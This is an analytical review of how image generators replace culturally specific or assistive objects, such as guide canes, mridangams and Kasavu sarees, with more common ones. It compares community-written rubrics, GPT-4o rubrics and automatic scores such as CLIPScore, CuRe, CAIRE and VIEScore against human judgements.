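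A culture's power could affect how people caption its objects, and counting the objects would not reveal this. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of Indian and Bangladeshi saris, but people caption the Indian ones "sari" and the others "Bangladeshi sari". A generator trained on this data would probably draw Indian saris for "sari", and might also draw saris with Indian features when the prompt says "Bangladeshi sari".

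Researchers could test this by choosing pairs of similar objects with equal caption counts, one from a dominant group and one from a less powerful group, and counting the substitutions in each direction. If frequency alone explains the substitutions, the two counts should be about equal. If hegemony plays a role, models should substitute the dominant group's object more often, especially where captions name it without a qualifier.

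The evidence from known errors is mixed. Generators drew Indian dishes for Pakistani food, which is consistent with hegemony, but they also drew Uzbek or Kyrgyz clothes for Azerbaijani ones, and neither group dominates Azerbaijan. These cases are weak evidence without counts of how often captions mention each object.

For now, "hegemonic" is more useful for describing who loses from a substitution than for explaining why it happened. An evaluator can detect a substitution without the word, using a criterion that names the object to look for, such as "no wooden walking sticks". This kind of criterion works the same way even when the wrong object, like the candy cane, doesn't come from a dominant group.

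## What makes a depiction faithful

A criterion such as "no wooden walking sticks" rules out one kind of wrong picture of a guide cane, but a picture of an umbrella would meet it too. An evaluator also has to decide what a correct picture contains. The evaluator could require it to resemble a photograph of the object, have the object's defining features, show something that would serve the object's purpose, or satisfy the community that uses the object, but none of these standards is enough alone.

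### Four standards

Comparing an image with a reference photograph works well when the subject has only one form, as with the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sri Lankan participants could not get a generator to draw the tower correctly.

Resemblance is less reliable for objects that vary or depend on small details. A folded guide cane looks little like an unfolded one. Johnson and colleagues used a picture in their workshops that showed an electronic device with raised metal dots in two irregular rows. It looks roughly like a braille device, but nobody could read it because a braille cell needs at least three rows.

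Checking the picture against a list of defining features would catch that error, but an absurd object can have every feature on a list. In another workshop picture, the cane was long and white and had a tip, but two parallel sticks came out of its handle. Few people writing a list in advance would think to include "only one stick".

An object's purpose explains why two sticks are wrong, but a different object can serve the same purpose. Someone can find a kerb with a broom handle, and two people can play Pallanguzhi with an egg box and dried beans. Any saree can be worn, but a participant from Kerala said of the Kasavu saree that "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree".

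Members of a community know these things, but they can also be wrong about their own community. The representative of a Kenyan organization for people with vision impairments, who worked with Thieme and colleagues, at first left farming out of a picture collection because he assumed that visually impaired people didn't farm. He added it after meeting many who did. People may also accept a picture they know is inaccurate, so the script for the UK workshops had separate questions about whether a company could show a picture and whether the picture was correct.

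The standards work better together because an object's purpose explains why a depiction needs a certain feature, evaluators can look for that feature, and people who use the object know which features matter.

### From a concept to a measurement

Johnson and colleagues take their method from Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who adapted it from the social sciences. Researchers there have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. The method has three steps:

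1. **Fix the concept.** Turn a broad idea into an explicit definition that refers to things people can observe.
2. **Build the instrument.** Write the instructions, scoring rules or software that will produce the measurements.
3. **Apply it.** Use the instrument on actual data.

For the guide cane, the broad idea is whether a picture is "culturally appropriate". The definition is a rubric of seven criteria, and the instrument is a person or an AI model with instructions for applying the criteria. The measurements are the pass or fail labels for 50 pictures.

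Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often jump from a broad idea straight to a measurement instrument, which hides the choices they made. Separating the steps lets more people take part. A blind person with no technical training can argue about what a cane should look like, but may have little to say about how to program an AI judge. Separating the steps also helps locate errors. If a walking stick passes as a blind person's cane, either the rubric has no criterion that excludes it or whoever applied the rubric made a mistake.

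A fourth process, which Wallach and colleagues call interrogation, checks whether the measurements are valid. They describe seven kinds of evidence and warn that comparing results with labelled data tests only a narrow part of validity. Researchers should also ask, for example, whether people dispute the definition, whether the scores combine in a sensible way, and what consequences the measurement has.

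### How statements became criteria

Johnson and colleagues held their online workshops between December 2024 and April 2025, with ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. In the UK, each participant invited a partner, usually a sighted friend or relative, and each pair had its own session. The facilitator read out a description of every picture. A blind member of the research team designed a template for the descriptions, so that every description of a cane covered its shape, material and colour. In India, groups of four or five discussed 16 pictures of a single object.

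The facilitators asked participants whether a company could show each picture to the public, and why. They then asked participants to list what a good picture of the object must include. The team sorted the answers into visible features and reasons. It dropped features that participants strongly disagreed about or considered less essential, and turned the rest into five to ten yes/no criteria per object. It used the reasons as themes to group the criteria.

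Each rubric comes from only a few people. Seven of the UK pairs discussed the guide cane, and six discussed the braille notetaker. The descriptions may also have influenced the results, because participants who relied on them could not object to details nobody mentioned.

### The guide cane rubric

Five of the seven criteria concern whether a blind person could use the cane, and the other two concern confusion with objects used mainly by sighted people. Johnson and colleagues explain these two themes but not every criterion, so some of the reasons in this table are inferences.

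| Criterion | Theme | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not deformed | Function | A bent or branching cane can't reliably probe the ground |
| No curved handle | Function | The user holds the cane diagonally and doesn't lean on it |
| Long stick, about five feet | Function | The tip has to reach obstacles before the user does |
| White sections | Function | Other people can see that the user is blind |
| Tip at the bottom | Function | The tip touches the ground and obstacles |
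| Not a wooden walking stick | Confusion | Mostly sighted people use walking sticks |
| No decorative stripes | Confusion | Stripes make it look like a candy cane |

The themes overlap. A user could find a kerb as well with a black cane as with a white one, so the white sections mainly help other people recognize the cane. A wooden walking stick fails on recognition, and it is also too short to work. Only the stripe criterion is purely about recognition, since a striped cane of the right length would work.

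A picture must meet every criterion to pass, so a guide cane with a missing tip fails just as a candy cane does, even though only the candy cane is a different object.

### The same ideas in southern India

The rubrics from Tamil Nadu and Kerala also cover both what makes an object recognizable and how it is used. A mridangam must not resemble a tabla or another drum, and it must have the straps along its body that players use to tune it. Pallanguzhi pieces must be large enough to distribute by hand, and the pits must hold several at once. A snake boat must be long and narrow, with rowers in pairs and one person standing to direct them.

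These rubrics add a third theme, customary arrangement. The mridangam must lie on its side, and the boat's rowers must face the stern and wear matching clothes.

Six of the ten criteria for the snake boat concern the rowers, and a boat without rowers meets all six automatically, so a generator could improve its score by leaving people out. Other criteria are easier to apply to a real object than to a picture. A mridangam's body must be jackwood and its heads goat, cow or buffalo skin, but a picture shows only colour and texture, and a different wood could look the same.

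### Rubrics written by GPT-4o

When Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o list each object's main visual features, they were asking it for rubrics to compare with the community's. Its criteria for the Kasavu saree were close to the community's, though it allowed silk as well as cotton. Others would have failed correct pictures or passed wrong ones:

- **Braille notetaker:** GPT-4o required a visual display, and it asked for "rows of raised dots" but not for valid braille cells.
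- **Guide cane:** It required a red band near the bottom, so an ordinary all-white cane would fail. It didn't require a straight handle.
- **Mridangam:** It left out the black disc on each head and allowed "minimal decorative carvings" on the body.
- **Pallanguzhi:** It required exactly seven pits in each row, though real boards can have five or six. It also required traditional motifs on the board or around it.
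- **Snake boat:** It required decorations such as colourful flags or cloth, and left out the shape of the stern.

Three of the four Indian rubrics thus require or allow ornament that the community rubrics don't require. An evaluator who used those three might reward a generator for the false decoration that people from Tamil Nadu objected to.

The comparison covers only one GPT-4o rubric per object, and newer models may know these objects better. The researchers who judged GPT-4o's criteria had also helped write the community rubrics, so they may have been inclined to treat differences as GPT-4o's mistakes. But some errors, such as requiring a screen on a braille notetaker, don't depend on anyone's preference.

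### Red tape and keyboards

Workshop participants disagreed about whether pictures of canes with red reflective tape were appropriate, so the team left red tape out of the rubric. The team also learned in the workshops that a red band often means the user is both deaf and blind. Red tape can therefore be correct in a picture of a deafblind person's cane but misleading in a picture of someone else's. The prompt "a photo of a guide cane" doesn't specify the user, so there is no good reason to require or forbid the tape.

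However, leaving out a disputed criterion favors the more permissive side, because it can only let more pictures pass. Here, the participants who accepted red tape got their way over those who objected to it. The rubric still forbids decorative stripes, so an evaluator has to decide when bands of red tape count as stripes. Two of the workshop canes had wide bands of tape "arranged like stripes".

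Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that dropping disputed criteria risks repeating the dominant views within a community. Whether this happens depends on what the minority wants. If most participants want to forbid a variant that a few people use, dropping the disputed ban protects those few. But if deafblind participants want pictures of their canes to show red bands, and the others consider this unnecessary, dropping the requirement removes the minority's concern from the measurement.

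Criteria that nobody at the workshops disputed may be a greater risk than disputed ones, because people who weren't there had no chance to object. For example, the blind participants were adults, and nobody seems to have pointed out that a young child's cane is much shorter than five feet.

Braille notetakers commonly have either a QWERTY keyboard, like a computer's, or a braille keyboard, with a few keys on each side of a space bar. Blind participants consistently preferred pictures with braille keyboards, which emphasize touch and fit a campaign for more public spending on accessible technology. But the rubric accepts both types, so an accurate picture of a QWERTY notetaker doesn't fail just because participants preferred the other kind.

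That seems the right decision for a test of accuracy, but it leaves the preference out of the score. An evaluator could record accuracy and preference separately by asking first whether the device is a valid notetaker and then whether it has the preferred keyboard. A charity choosing a campaign picture could use both answers, and a researcher counting substitutions would need only the first.

Other criteria treat a preference as a requirement. The saree must show its pleats and drape, but a Kasavu saree is still one when folded, just as a mridangam is still one when standing on end in a shop. Applying the rubric to photographs of genuine objects is one way to find such criteria. If a genuine object fails a criterion, that criterion describes how people want to see the object rather than what the object is.

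A community has every right to such preferences, and Johnson and colleagues set out to measure appropriateness, not accuracy alone.

### How well the rubrics match what participants said

Two members of the team checked the rubrics by applying them to the 84 workshop pictures and comparing the labels with the participants' majority judgments. For each object, the labels matched the majority judgment on over 80% of the pictures. The counts in this table come from the published percentages.

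| Object | Pictures | Majority accepted | Rubric passed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 10 | 2 | 3 | 90% |
| Braille notetaker | 10 | 3 | 2 | 90% |
| Pallanguzhi | 16 | 5 | 4 | 81% |
| Mridangam | 16 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Kasavu saree | 16 | 8 | 5 | 81% |
| Chundan Vallam | 16 | 4 | 1 | 81% |

This is weak evidence because the team wrote the rubrics from the same judgments of the same pictures. Johnson and colleagues say a better check would use new pictures and new judgments.

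Participants rejected most of the pictures, so a rubric could often agree with them just by rejecting everything. The mridangam rubric rejected all 16 of its pictures and still matched the majority on 88% of them. Across all six objects, rejecting every picture would have matched the majority on 60 of 84, or 71%. The rubrics matched on 71, or 85%, which is a smaller improvement than readers might assume from "over 80%". Perfect agreement isn't a realistic goal, since participants disagreed with each other about a third of the pictures.

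The rubrics' mistakes are mostly from being too strict. They rejected 11 of the 24 pictures that a majority of participants accepted, and passed only two that the majority rejected. This is partly because the Indian participants could choose "needs improvement", which the team counted as acceptance, while a picture that needs improvement will often fail at least one criterion. The low pass rates for newer generators are therefore probably lower than the share of pictures that people from these communities would accept. For example, none of the 50 newer snake boats passed, but participants had accepted three workshop boats that the rubric rejected.

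### Collections of good examples

A community can also define a faithful picture by collecting examples. Thieme and colleagues spent three months with one organization for people with vision impairments in Kenya and two for people with dwarfism, in Kenya and the United States. Each organization set out to build a library of 400 pictures that represent its members well. Its representative explained why each picture was good and marked the people and objects that mattered most.

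The reasons given for what a faithful picture should show often concerned how people use the object. A representative of a Kenyan organization for people with vision impairments wanted pictures of braille devices to include the user's hands on the device, because this shows how a person reads it. A rubric that covered only the device would not check for the hands.

The representatives later rated about 300 generated pictures per community. One picture showed a person of short stature standing on a stepping stool at a blackboard. A simple checklist would record that the stool was present, but the representative of the Kenyan dwarfism organization noticed that the person could easily fall off it. She explained that the stools her community uses fold up and have a second step. As with the guide cane, someone who used the object could see that it wouldn't work properly.

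A library of examples can accommodate disagreement by including both versions, such as canes with and without red tape, so nobody has to decide which is normal. Leaving out disputed examples narrows what counts as good, whereas dropping a disputed criterion widens it. At a workshop in Nairobi, some visually impaired people worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes, but recognized that excluding those pictures would marginalize rural members. The representative proposed asking rural members, since simply dropping the disputed pictures would have left farmers out of the library.

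A library also has to balance showing life as it is with showing what people hope for. The representative of the American organization said she would still want some pictures to show strangers staring at people with dwarfism, because her community experiences this. Showing only full acceptance would make the collection more hopeful but less accurate.

Thieme and colleagues have not yet shown that the libraries improve generators or automatic judges. Most of the pictures are of people, so a similar library for objects would need many more views of each device.

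### Beyond the object itself

Qadri and colleagues argue that lists of visible features are too "thin" to judge how a picture represents a culture. They borrow the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose example was a wink. A thin description records that someone closed one eye, while a thick one explains what the wink meant. Qadri and colleagues held workshops with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, and found that participants judged pictures in five ways. The guide cane examples in this table are invented.

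| Category | What is wrong | Example from the workshops | Guide cane example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The object has the wrong form | A misshapen Lotus Tower | A curved handle |
| Missingness | Something expected is absent | No beaches in pictures of Sri Lanka | No canes in any picture of blind people |
| Specificity | The details belong to another group | A sari from a different region | A deafblind person's cane without red bands |
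| Coherence | The parts don't belong together | Chinese-looking lanterns at a Sri Lankan new year | A blind person leaning on the cane |
| Connotation | The picture suggests something unwelcome | Beards on all the Pakistani men | Cane users who always look helpless |

Johnson and colleagues' guide cane rubric mainly covers incorrectness. The UK facilitators asked participants to judge the cane and ignore the scene around it. A perfectly drawn guide cane would therefore pass all seven criteria even if the picture showed someone leaning on it like a walking stick, which would mislead viewers about how the cane is used.

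Adding criteria can't capture everything. Participants sometimes struggled to explain to Qadri and colleagues why a picture was wrong, and said only that it had a "vibe" or an "energy". One Sri Lankan participant thought a group discussion would reveal more than someone working alone could, even with a guideline. But discussions are slow and hard to repeat for every new generator.

Qadri and colleagues also argue that there is no single correct way to represent a culture. In their workshop in Pakistan, for example, participants debated whether pictures of their cities should look "very clean" or include stray cats and electricity poles, and either choice could suit some purpose. But the argument applies less well to the identity of an object. Whether a pattern of dots is readable braille doesn't depend on how anyone wants blind people to appear. Qadri and colleagues suggest that simpler measures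 may be suitable for incorrectness, though they haven't tested this.

Substitution is mostly a factual error, so a short rubric can catch much of it if people who know the object choose the criteria. Adding a criterion for how the person holds the cane could catch the picture of someone leaning on it. Whether the person looks helpless is harder to settle with a yes/no list, because viewers can agree on everything visible and still disagree about what the picture suggests.

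## Automatic scores and what they miss

Checking pictures against a rubric by hand is slow, so researchers who evaluate thousands of them often have a program score them. When a prompt asks for a guide cane, the program can detect substitution only if it gives a clearly lower score to a picture of a walking stick than to a picture of a guide cane. None of the studies in this section tested that pair of objects, so the conclusions about canes are inferences from how each score works.

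### Similarity to the prompt

CLIPScore, which Hessel and colleagues proposed in 2021 for judging image captions, measures how well a picture matches a text. It takes CLIP's vector I for the picture and its vector T for the prompt and computes

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(I, T), 0)

The maximum sets negative cosines to 0, and the factor of 2.5 spreads out the scores, because cosines between images and texts are usually small in practice.

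Suppose CLIP's vectors had only two numbers, the first for resemblance to a walking stick and the second for resemblance to a guide cane, which blind people use. A picture of a walking stick would have the vector (1, 0), and a picture of a guide cane would have (0, 1). If few of CLIP's training captions contained the words "guide cane", its vector for the prompt might depend mainly on "cane" and be closer to the walking stick, at (0.8, 0.6). If CLIP had learned the name properly, the prompt's vector might be (0.6, 0.8).

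| Picture | CLIPScore if CLIP barely knows the name | CLIPScore if CLIP knows the name |
|---|---|---|
| Walking stick | 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0 | 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 |
| Guide cane | 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 | 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0 |

In the first column, the picture of the substitute scores higher than the picture of the real object. This hypothetical CLIP distinguishes the two pictures perfectly, so the error comes entirely from the name.

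CLIPScore would detect a walking stick drawn in place of a guide cane only if CLIP had learned the name "guide cane" well and someone had worked out how a picture of a real guide cane scores. The evaluator needs that second score because they usually have one picture and no correct one to compare it with, so they must judge it against a cut-off, and a cut-off that suits kitchens may not suit canes.

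Evaluators can also compare the generated image with photographs of the real object instead of the prompt, computing the cosine between pictures so that the score doesn't depend on the object's name. This has a better chance of catching the walking stick, because CLIP recognized assistive objects far more reliably from five example pictures than from their names. But evaluators have to find suitable photographs, including some of folded canes.

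### Response to added detail

*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a generator that has learned an object well should be able to draw it from the name alone, so adding the object's category or country to the prompt should change the pictures very little. The benchmark has 300 artifacts linked to 64 countries, each with a name, a category and a region, such as "banku", "dumpling" and "Ghana".

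Given the prompt "banku", a generator drew a bank. When "Ghana" was added, it drew a man. It drew food only when the prompt also mentioned dumplings, and a Ghanaian rater said the result looked like a generic dumpling.

When the prompt asked for an Ethiopian jebena, a clay coffee pot, DALL-E 3 drew things that didn't look like pottery. Adding more information didn't fix this, though it did improve the picture of a Greek amphora.

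One of the CuRe scores compares pictures made from the name alone with pictures made from the category alone:

S(name) = cos(pictures for the name, pictures for the category)

It was 0.83 for pierogi, which the generator drew much like its other dumplings, and 0.49 for banku. A second score measures the effect of adding the category to the prompt:

change = 0.5 + S(name and category) − S(name)

If adding "dumpling" raised S to 0.85 for both foods (an invented figure), the change score would be 0.52 for pierogi and 0.86 for banku. A higher score suggests that the generator got less information from the name.

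The second score, which measures change, can miss a case like the jebena. If the pictures look equally unlike pottery before and after the extra detail, this score stays near 0.5, as it would for a familiar object. The first score would still be low, so an evaluator should look at both.

Neither score would detect a walking stick drawn in place of a guide cane if the category were "cane". If a generator draws walking sticks for both "cane" and "guide cane", S is high and adding the category changes nothing, so both scores suggest that the generator can draw guide canes well. The method can detect a bank drawn for a dumpling because a bank is outside the category, but it gives a good score to a substitute that is the most common member of the right category.

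A better test would be to add a description of the guide cane's shape to the prompt instead of its category. If the model then drew guide canes rather than walking sticks, the name alone was not enough to produce them.

Rege and colleagues compared their scores with ratings that three people from each artifact's country gave to pictures from three generators. In one question, raters judged how likely it was that the picture showed the named object, which is close to judging whether it had been replaced. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and these answers, where 1 means the score ranks the pictures in the same order as people do and 0 means no relation. All the scores in the table use SigLIP 2, a newer Google model that works much like CLIP.

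| Score | FLUX.1 Dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to real photographs | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Similarity to the name | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Similarity to the name, averaged with similarity to category and region (CuRe) | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| S(name) (CuRe) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Change score, sign reversed (CuRe) | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.03 |

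The abstract calls the CuRe scores' correlations "much stronger" than those of earlier scores. This is true compared with scores that measure only whether a picture looks relevant to a country, which had correlations between −0.02 and 0.15 on this question. The best CuRe score's correlation is only 0.02 or 0.03 higher than that of plain similarity to the name. The two scores based on the generator's own pictures do somewhat worse, but they need no photographs, which is useful for objects that few people have photographed.

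A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in the ranks. A score could reach that level if it dropped only for obvious failures, such as the bank, and not for any substitute that resembles the real object.

### Looking the object up

A scoring model that has learned little about an object could look it up. Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues (2025), in *CAIRE*, use this approach to rate how relevant a picture is to any culture the user names, from 1 to 5. Their system works in three steps:

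1. It compares the picture's vector with those of pictures in BabelNet, a knowledge base with 6 million entries, and collects the entries attached to the 20 closest pictures.
2. Among these entries, it chooses the one whose name has the highest cosine with the picture.
3. A language model reads the Wikipedia article for that entry, usually along with the picture, and rates its relevance to each culture.

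Given a photograph of a pysanka, a decorated Slavic egg, the system found candidates that included "Easter", "Easter egg" and "Romania". It correctly but narrowly chose "Pysanka", with a cosine similarity of 0.524 against 0.516 for "Easter". This choice, like CLIPScore, depends on the link between names and pictures.

On 68 rare cultural concepts, the system found the right entry 86% of the time, and most of its errors involved concepts missing from the knowledge base. In those cases it uses the closest entry it has instead of reporting that it found nothing. For a Namahage, a demon-like figure from Japanese folklore, it returned "Oni", another Japanese demon. For a thangka, a type of Tibetan painting, it returned "Tibetan art".

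Yayavaram and colleagues point out that such mistakes often do little harm to the final rating, since an article about an oni still points to Japan. But with one of the language models, supplying the correct article by hand raised the system's F1 score from 65.5 to 77.7 out of 100. F1 penalizes both missed cultures and wrongly added ones.

A picture can fit the right culture but show the wrong object, and an evaluator of substitution needs to find that error. A tabla drawn in place of a mridangam would rate as highly relevant to India, because both are Indian drums. For *Beyond Aesthetics* (Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024), Brazilians rated pictures that Google's Imagen 2 had made of named Brazilian foods, landmarks and art. They said that 94% of the pictures showed something one might see in Brazil, but the foods averaged only 1.9 out of 5 for matching their descriptions, where 2 meant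 some resemblance with major differences.

The system also never receives the prompt, so it can't check the image against a request for a guide cane. It might give the walking stick a low rating for relevance to blind people, if the user included that label. It would be more direct to skip the rating and look at which entry the system chose, since "walking stick" instead of "white cane" would reveal the substitution.

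This would work only if the system could tell similar everyday objects apart, and the evidence on that is less encouraging than the 86%. On 2,630 categories of man-made objects from ImageNet, it found the exact entry 11.6% of the time and placed it among the first 20 in 27.9% of cases. Telling two kinds of cane apart is probably more like this test than like recognizing a pysanka, which resembles few other things.

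Hybrid objects are also a problem. A white cane with a curved handle, for example, has no entry of its own, so the system would have to link it to either a guide cane or a walking stick, and either link would hide the error.

### Variety

Kannen and colleagues' CUBE benchmark separates two abilities. Cultural awareness, which is relevant to substitution, means drawing a named artifact correctly, as judged by people. Cultural diversity, which is relevant to defaults, means drawing a wide range of artifacts when the prompt names only a general kind, such as "tourist landmarks".

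To measure diversity, the researchers generate eight pictures and match each one to its closest real artifact in a collection of about 300,000. They then calculate the Vendi score, which gives the effective number of different items in a set. If two pictures count as identical when they match the same artifact and as completely different otherwise, the standard version of the score is

V = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

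where pᵢ is the share of pictures that match artifact i. Eight pictures of one landmark give 1, and eight pictures of different landmarks give 8. If six pictures show one landmark and two show another, the score is about 1.75.

The final diversity score is V/8 multiplied by the pictures' average quality, which is measured from 0 to 1. Imagen 2's pictures of dishes had 91% of the maximum variety but an average quality of 0.27, so their final score was 0.24. The quality figure comes from HPSv2, a model trained on people's choices between generated pictures. Kannen and colleagues acknowledge that HPSv2's training data may not cover rare cultural artifacts.

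A set of pictures can score as varied even if every object is wrong, because the method matches each picture to some real artifact, however poor the resemblance. Eight invented dishes that each look slightly like a different real dish would count as eight different dishes. In a small check by people, the matching was right only about 70% of the time. Weighting by quality helps only if the quality model gives the wrong dishes low scores, and it may give a high score to an attractive picture of a nonexistent dish.

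A variety score compares a generator's pictures with each other, so it cannot detect a walking stick drawn in place of a guide cane. Suppose a generator responds to "a mobility aid for a blind person" with a crutch, a hiking pole, a shepherd's crook and five different walking sticks. It would get full marks for variety, although a blind person could not use any of these objects to find a kerb. A generator that drew a perfect guide cane every time would get the lowest possible score.

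Kannen and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.016) across countries between faithfulness ratings and the variety of Imagen 2's pictures. That figure averages three correlations, ranging from −0.25 for art to 0.44 for landmarks, each based on only eight countries, so it is weak evidence that faithfulness and variety are unrelated.

Rege and colleagues measured how much pictures of one artifact differed as the prompt gave more or less detail. For the two newer generators, more variety went with lower human ratings of whether the picture showed the named object (a correlation of −0.23). A generator that has not learned an object may draw something different each time, as with the bank, the man and the dumpling. But a generator may also draw the same walking stick every time, so low variety does not guarantee accuracy.

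### How well existing scores track people's judgements

Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *CULTURALFRAMES*, compared existing scores with more than 10,000 human ratings. They used 983 prompts about social life, such as a family meal or a religious ceremony, in ten countries to generate 3,637 pictures with four models, including GPT Image-1 and Imagen 3. Three people from the relevant country rated each picture, and 44% of their ratings were below full marks for matching the prompt.

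UnifiedReward and VIEScore correlated best with human ratings of how well pictures matched their prompts, at 0.31 and 0.30. UnifiedReward is an open model trained on human judgements of pictures, and VIEScore has GPT-4o rate a picture and explain the rating. CLIPScore did consistently worse. All of the scores correlated poorly with human ratings of image quality, and one trained specifically to judge quality had a correlation of about 0.

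The best automatic scores correlated with human ratings nearly as well as human raters did with each other, which was only 0.38, but this comparison makes the automatic scores look better than they are. People often disagreed about how severe a fault was, even when they noticed the same one. For example, two raters both complained that the pierogi in a picture weren't pierogi, but one gave it 0 for matching the prompt and the other gave it 0.5.

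VIEScore can miss a substitution altogether, as its explanations show. One prompt was for a Japanese family eating osechi-ryori, the traditional New Year's dishes. A Japanese rater said the food looked more like sushi, but VIEScore's explanation listed the prominent osechi-ryori as a strength of the picture. For a prompt about Brazil's Aparecida shrine, a rater saw a generic Catholic church, while VIEScore's explanation described a close match. In both cases, the image model replaced the requested subject with a more widely known one of the same general kind.

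These are selected examples, but a broader comparison gave a similar result. Nayak and colleagues had four language models rate how well VIEScore's explanations covered the faults people had described, and the average rating was 2.19 out of 5. Because the prompts describe whole scenes, many of those faults concern clothing, gestures or missing people, and the study doesn't give a separate figure for wrong objects.

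### When the scorer and the generator share a gap

All of these scores depend on models trained largely on web data, as the generators were, so a scorer may score a walking stick as correct for the same reason the generator drew it. The average score would then be least reliable for the objects the generator draws worst.

Rege and colleagues describe a related problem, "generative entanglement", in which a scoring model overrates a generator because both were trained on some of the same data. Stable Diffusion and one of the CLIP models they used for scoring were both trained on LAION-2B. That CLIP model gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a higher average score than FLUX.1 Dev (0.240 to 0.218), although people rated the two about equally on whether they drew the named object (2.18 and 2.25 out of 5).

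However, Stable Diffusion 1.5 also scored higher with SigLIP 2, by 0.107 to 0.094, and SigLIP 2 was trained on different data, so shared training pictures can't be the whole explanation. Stable Diffusion 1.5's lead over DALL-E 3 fits that explanation better, since it was 0.021 with the LAION model and only 0.002 with SigLIP 2.

Two models can also share a gap without being entangled. Massiceti and colleagues found assistive objects scarce in all three datasets they searched, so two models with no training pictures in common could still both have been trained on few or no pictures of guide canes. Choosing a scorer with different training data may therefore not help.

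More suggestive evidence comes from scorers and generators making similar mistakes. Rege and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate pictures and explain its ratings. It praised a picture meant to show Chuseok, a Korean harvest festival, for details that were accurate for China. Bayramli and colleagues had found that generators sometimes drew Chinese clothing when asked for Korean dress. The two studies used different models and tests, but in both, models mistook Chinese details for Korean ones.

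There is also evidence that a scorer's training data doesn't fully determine its gap. In the study by Yayavaram and colleagues, looking up Wikipedia articles raised one language model's F1 from 41.0 to 65.5, so outside information can make up for some of what a model hasn't learned. UnifiedReward's scores had a correlation of 0.31 with human judgments, compared with 0.17 for the model it was built from. The extra training covered judging pictures in general, not culture in particular, which suggests that the original model already had some relevant knowledge but used it badly. Rewriting VIEScore's instructions helped much less, raising its correlation from 0.30 to 0.32.

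A scorer could also give a low score to a picture that a generator trained on the same data couldn't improve, because scoring doesn't require drawing the object. On balance, the scorer and generator are likely to share a gap when the score relies on the object's name, and less likely to when it compares the picture with real photographs.

A shared gap could make a failed repair look successful. Nayak and colleagues had a language model add cultural details to 200 prompts that had produced poor pictures, then generated new ones with FLUX.1 Dev. The average VIEScore rose from 7.3 to 8.4 out of 10. The improvement may be real, but VIEScore is a poor test of whether the food is now correct, because it can mistake sushi for osechi-ryori.

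Researchers could test directly whether the scorer and the generator share a gap by photographing pairs of real objects, such as guide canes and walking sticks, and scoring both photographs against the rarer object's name. A scorer that can't distinguish the two objects would score the right photograph higher about half the time, and one that links the rarer object's name to the common object would do so less often. Researchers could then check whether the scorer fails on the same objects as the generator. If it failed mostly on other objects, the score could still catch many substitutions.

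## Whether people notice the substitute

Researchers test automatic scores by comparing them with people's judgements. Someone who has never seen a guide cane may accept a picture of a walking stick as correct, and a score that matches that person's judgement will contain the same mistake. Evaluators therefore have to decide whose judgement to use as the standard.

### Disagreement among people who know the object

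In Johnson and colleagues' workshops, participants disagreed with each other about roughly a third of the pictures. The share was 13% for the snake boat, 25% each for the mridangam and the Kasavu saree, 30% for the guide cane, 40% for the braille notetaker and 63% for the Pallanguzhi.

Disagreement on a third of the pictures is less than it sounds, because one dissenter is enough for a picture to count as disputed. If four people each give the usual verdict on 90% of pictures, independently of one another, all four will give it on only 66%. With seven such people the figure falls to 48%, so results for objects with different numbers of judges aren't strictly comparable. The Indian participants also posted their ratings in a shared chat, which may have drawn their answers closer together.

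Four people judged each object, so the number of judges can't explain the gap between the snake boat and the Pallanguzhi, and Johnson and colleagues don't explain it. Real Pallanguzhi boards have five to seven pits in a row, so people who grew up with different boards may have different ideas of a normal one. The team also counted tied votes as rejections, so half the judges may have accepted some of the boards that the study lists as inappropriate.

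### Facts and preferences

These figures come from asking whether a company could show the picture, so they combine disagreements about what the object looks like with disagreements about which pictures people want to see. In India, the imaginary company wanted pictures for a tourism advertisement, so a participant could reject an accurate picture of a board because it looked drab. The UK facilitators also asked whether each picture was correct, but the published figures don't show disagreement on that question separately.

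Explaining the reason for a verdict can help separate gaps in knowledge from differences in preference. If someone accepts a picture of a braille device and then learns that its dots don't form braille cells, they will probably change their mind. Someone who prefers notetakers with a braille keyboard already knows that other keyboards exist, so pointing this out won't change their preference. To count substitutions, an evaluator could record people's verdicts before and after a discussion and attribute the disagreements that disappear to gaps in knowledge.

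### Bavarian lederhosen in Switzerland

People can miss a substitute even in pictures of their own country. For *Back to the Communities*, researchers from eight countries used Google's Gemini to make 312 pictures of people, breakfasts, birthday parties and other parts of life in those countries. Each researcher rated the pictures of their own country, as did two or three other people from it.

Some pictures of Switzerland showed Bavarian lederhosen, which come from southern Germany. The only Swiss German evaluator consistently marked down pictures with this mistake, but the two French-speaking Swiss evaluators did not notice it. For one such picture, the Swiss German gave 1 out of 5 for coherence, while the French speakers gave 5 and 4. The researchers suggest that French-speaking Swiss are less familiar with the cultures of central Switzerland and Germany.

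This is one person's judgement, but it shows how the usual ways of combining ratings can hide a correct objection. A majority vote would have accepted the picture, and the three scores average a respectable 3.3. If all three evaluators had spoken French, they would have agreed and the study would have recorded no problem.

High agreement can mean that the evaluators share a blind spot. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement over seven questions averaged 0.53 for the Pakistani group and 0.42 for the Irish group, each made up of women of similar ages. It averaged 0.29 for the Swiss group and −0.06 for the Nigerian group. These numbers are rough because each group had about three people, but they fit the researchers' view that similar people agree more.

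The French-speaking Swiss had missed a fact, but some of the other disagreements were about values. The only woman in the Nigerian group found one picture of a Nigerian person demeaning, while the two men did not. They could disagree about this without any of them being wrong about Nigeria.

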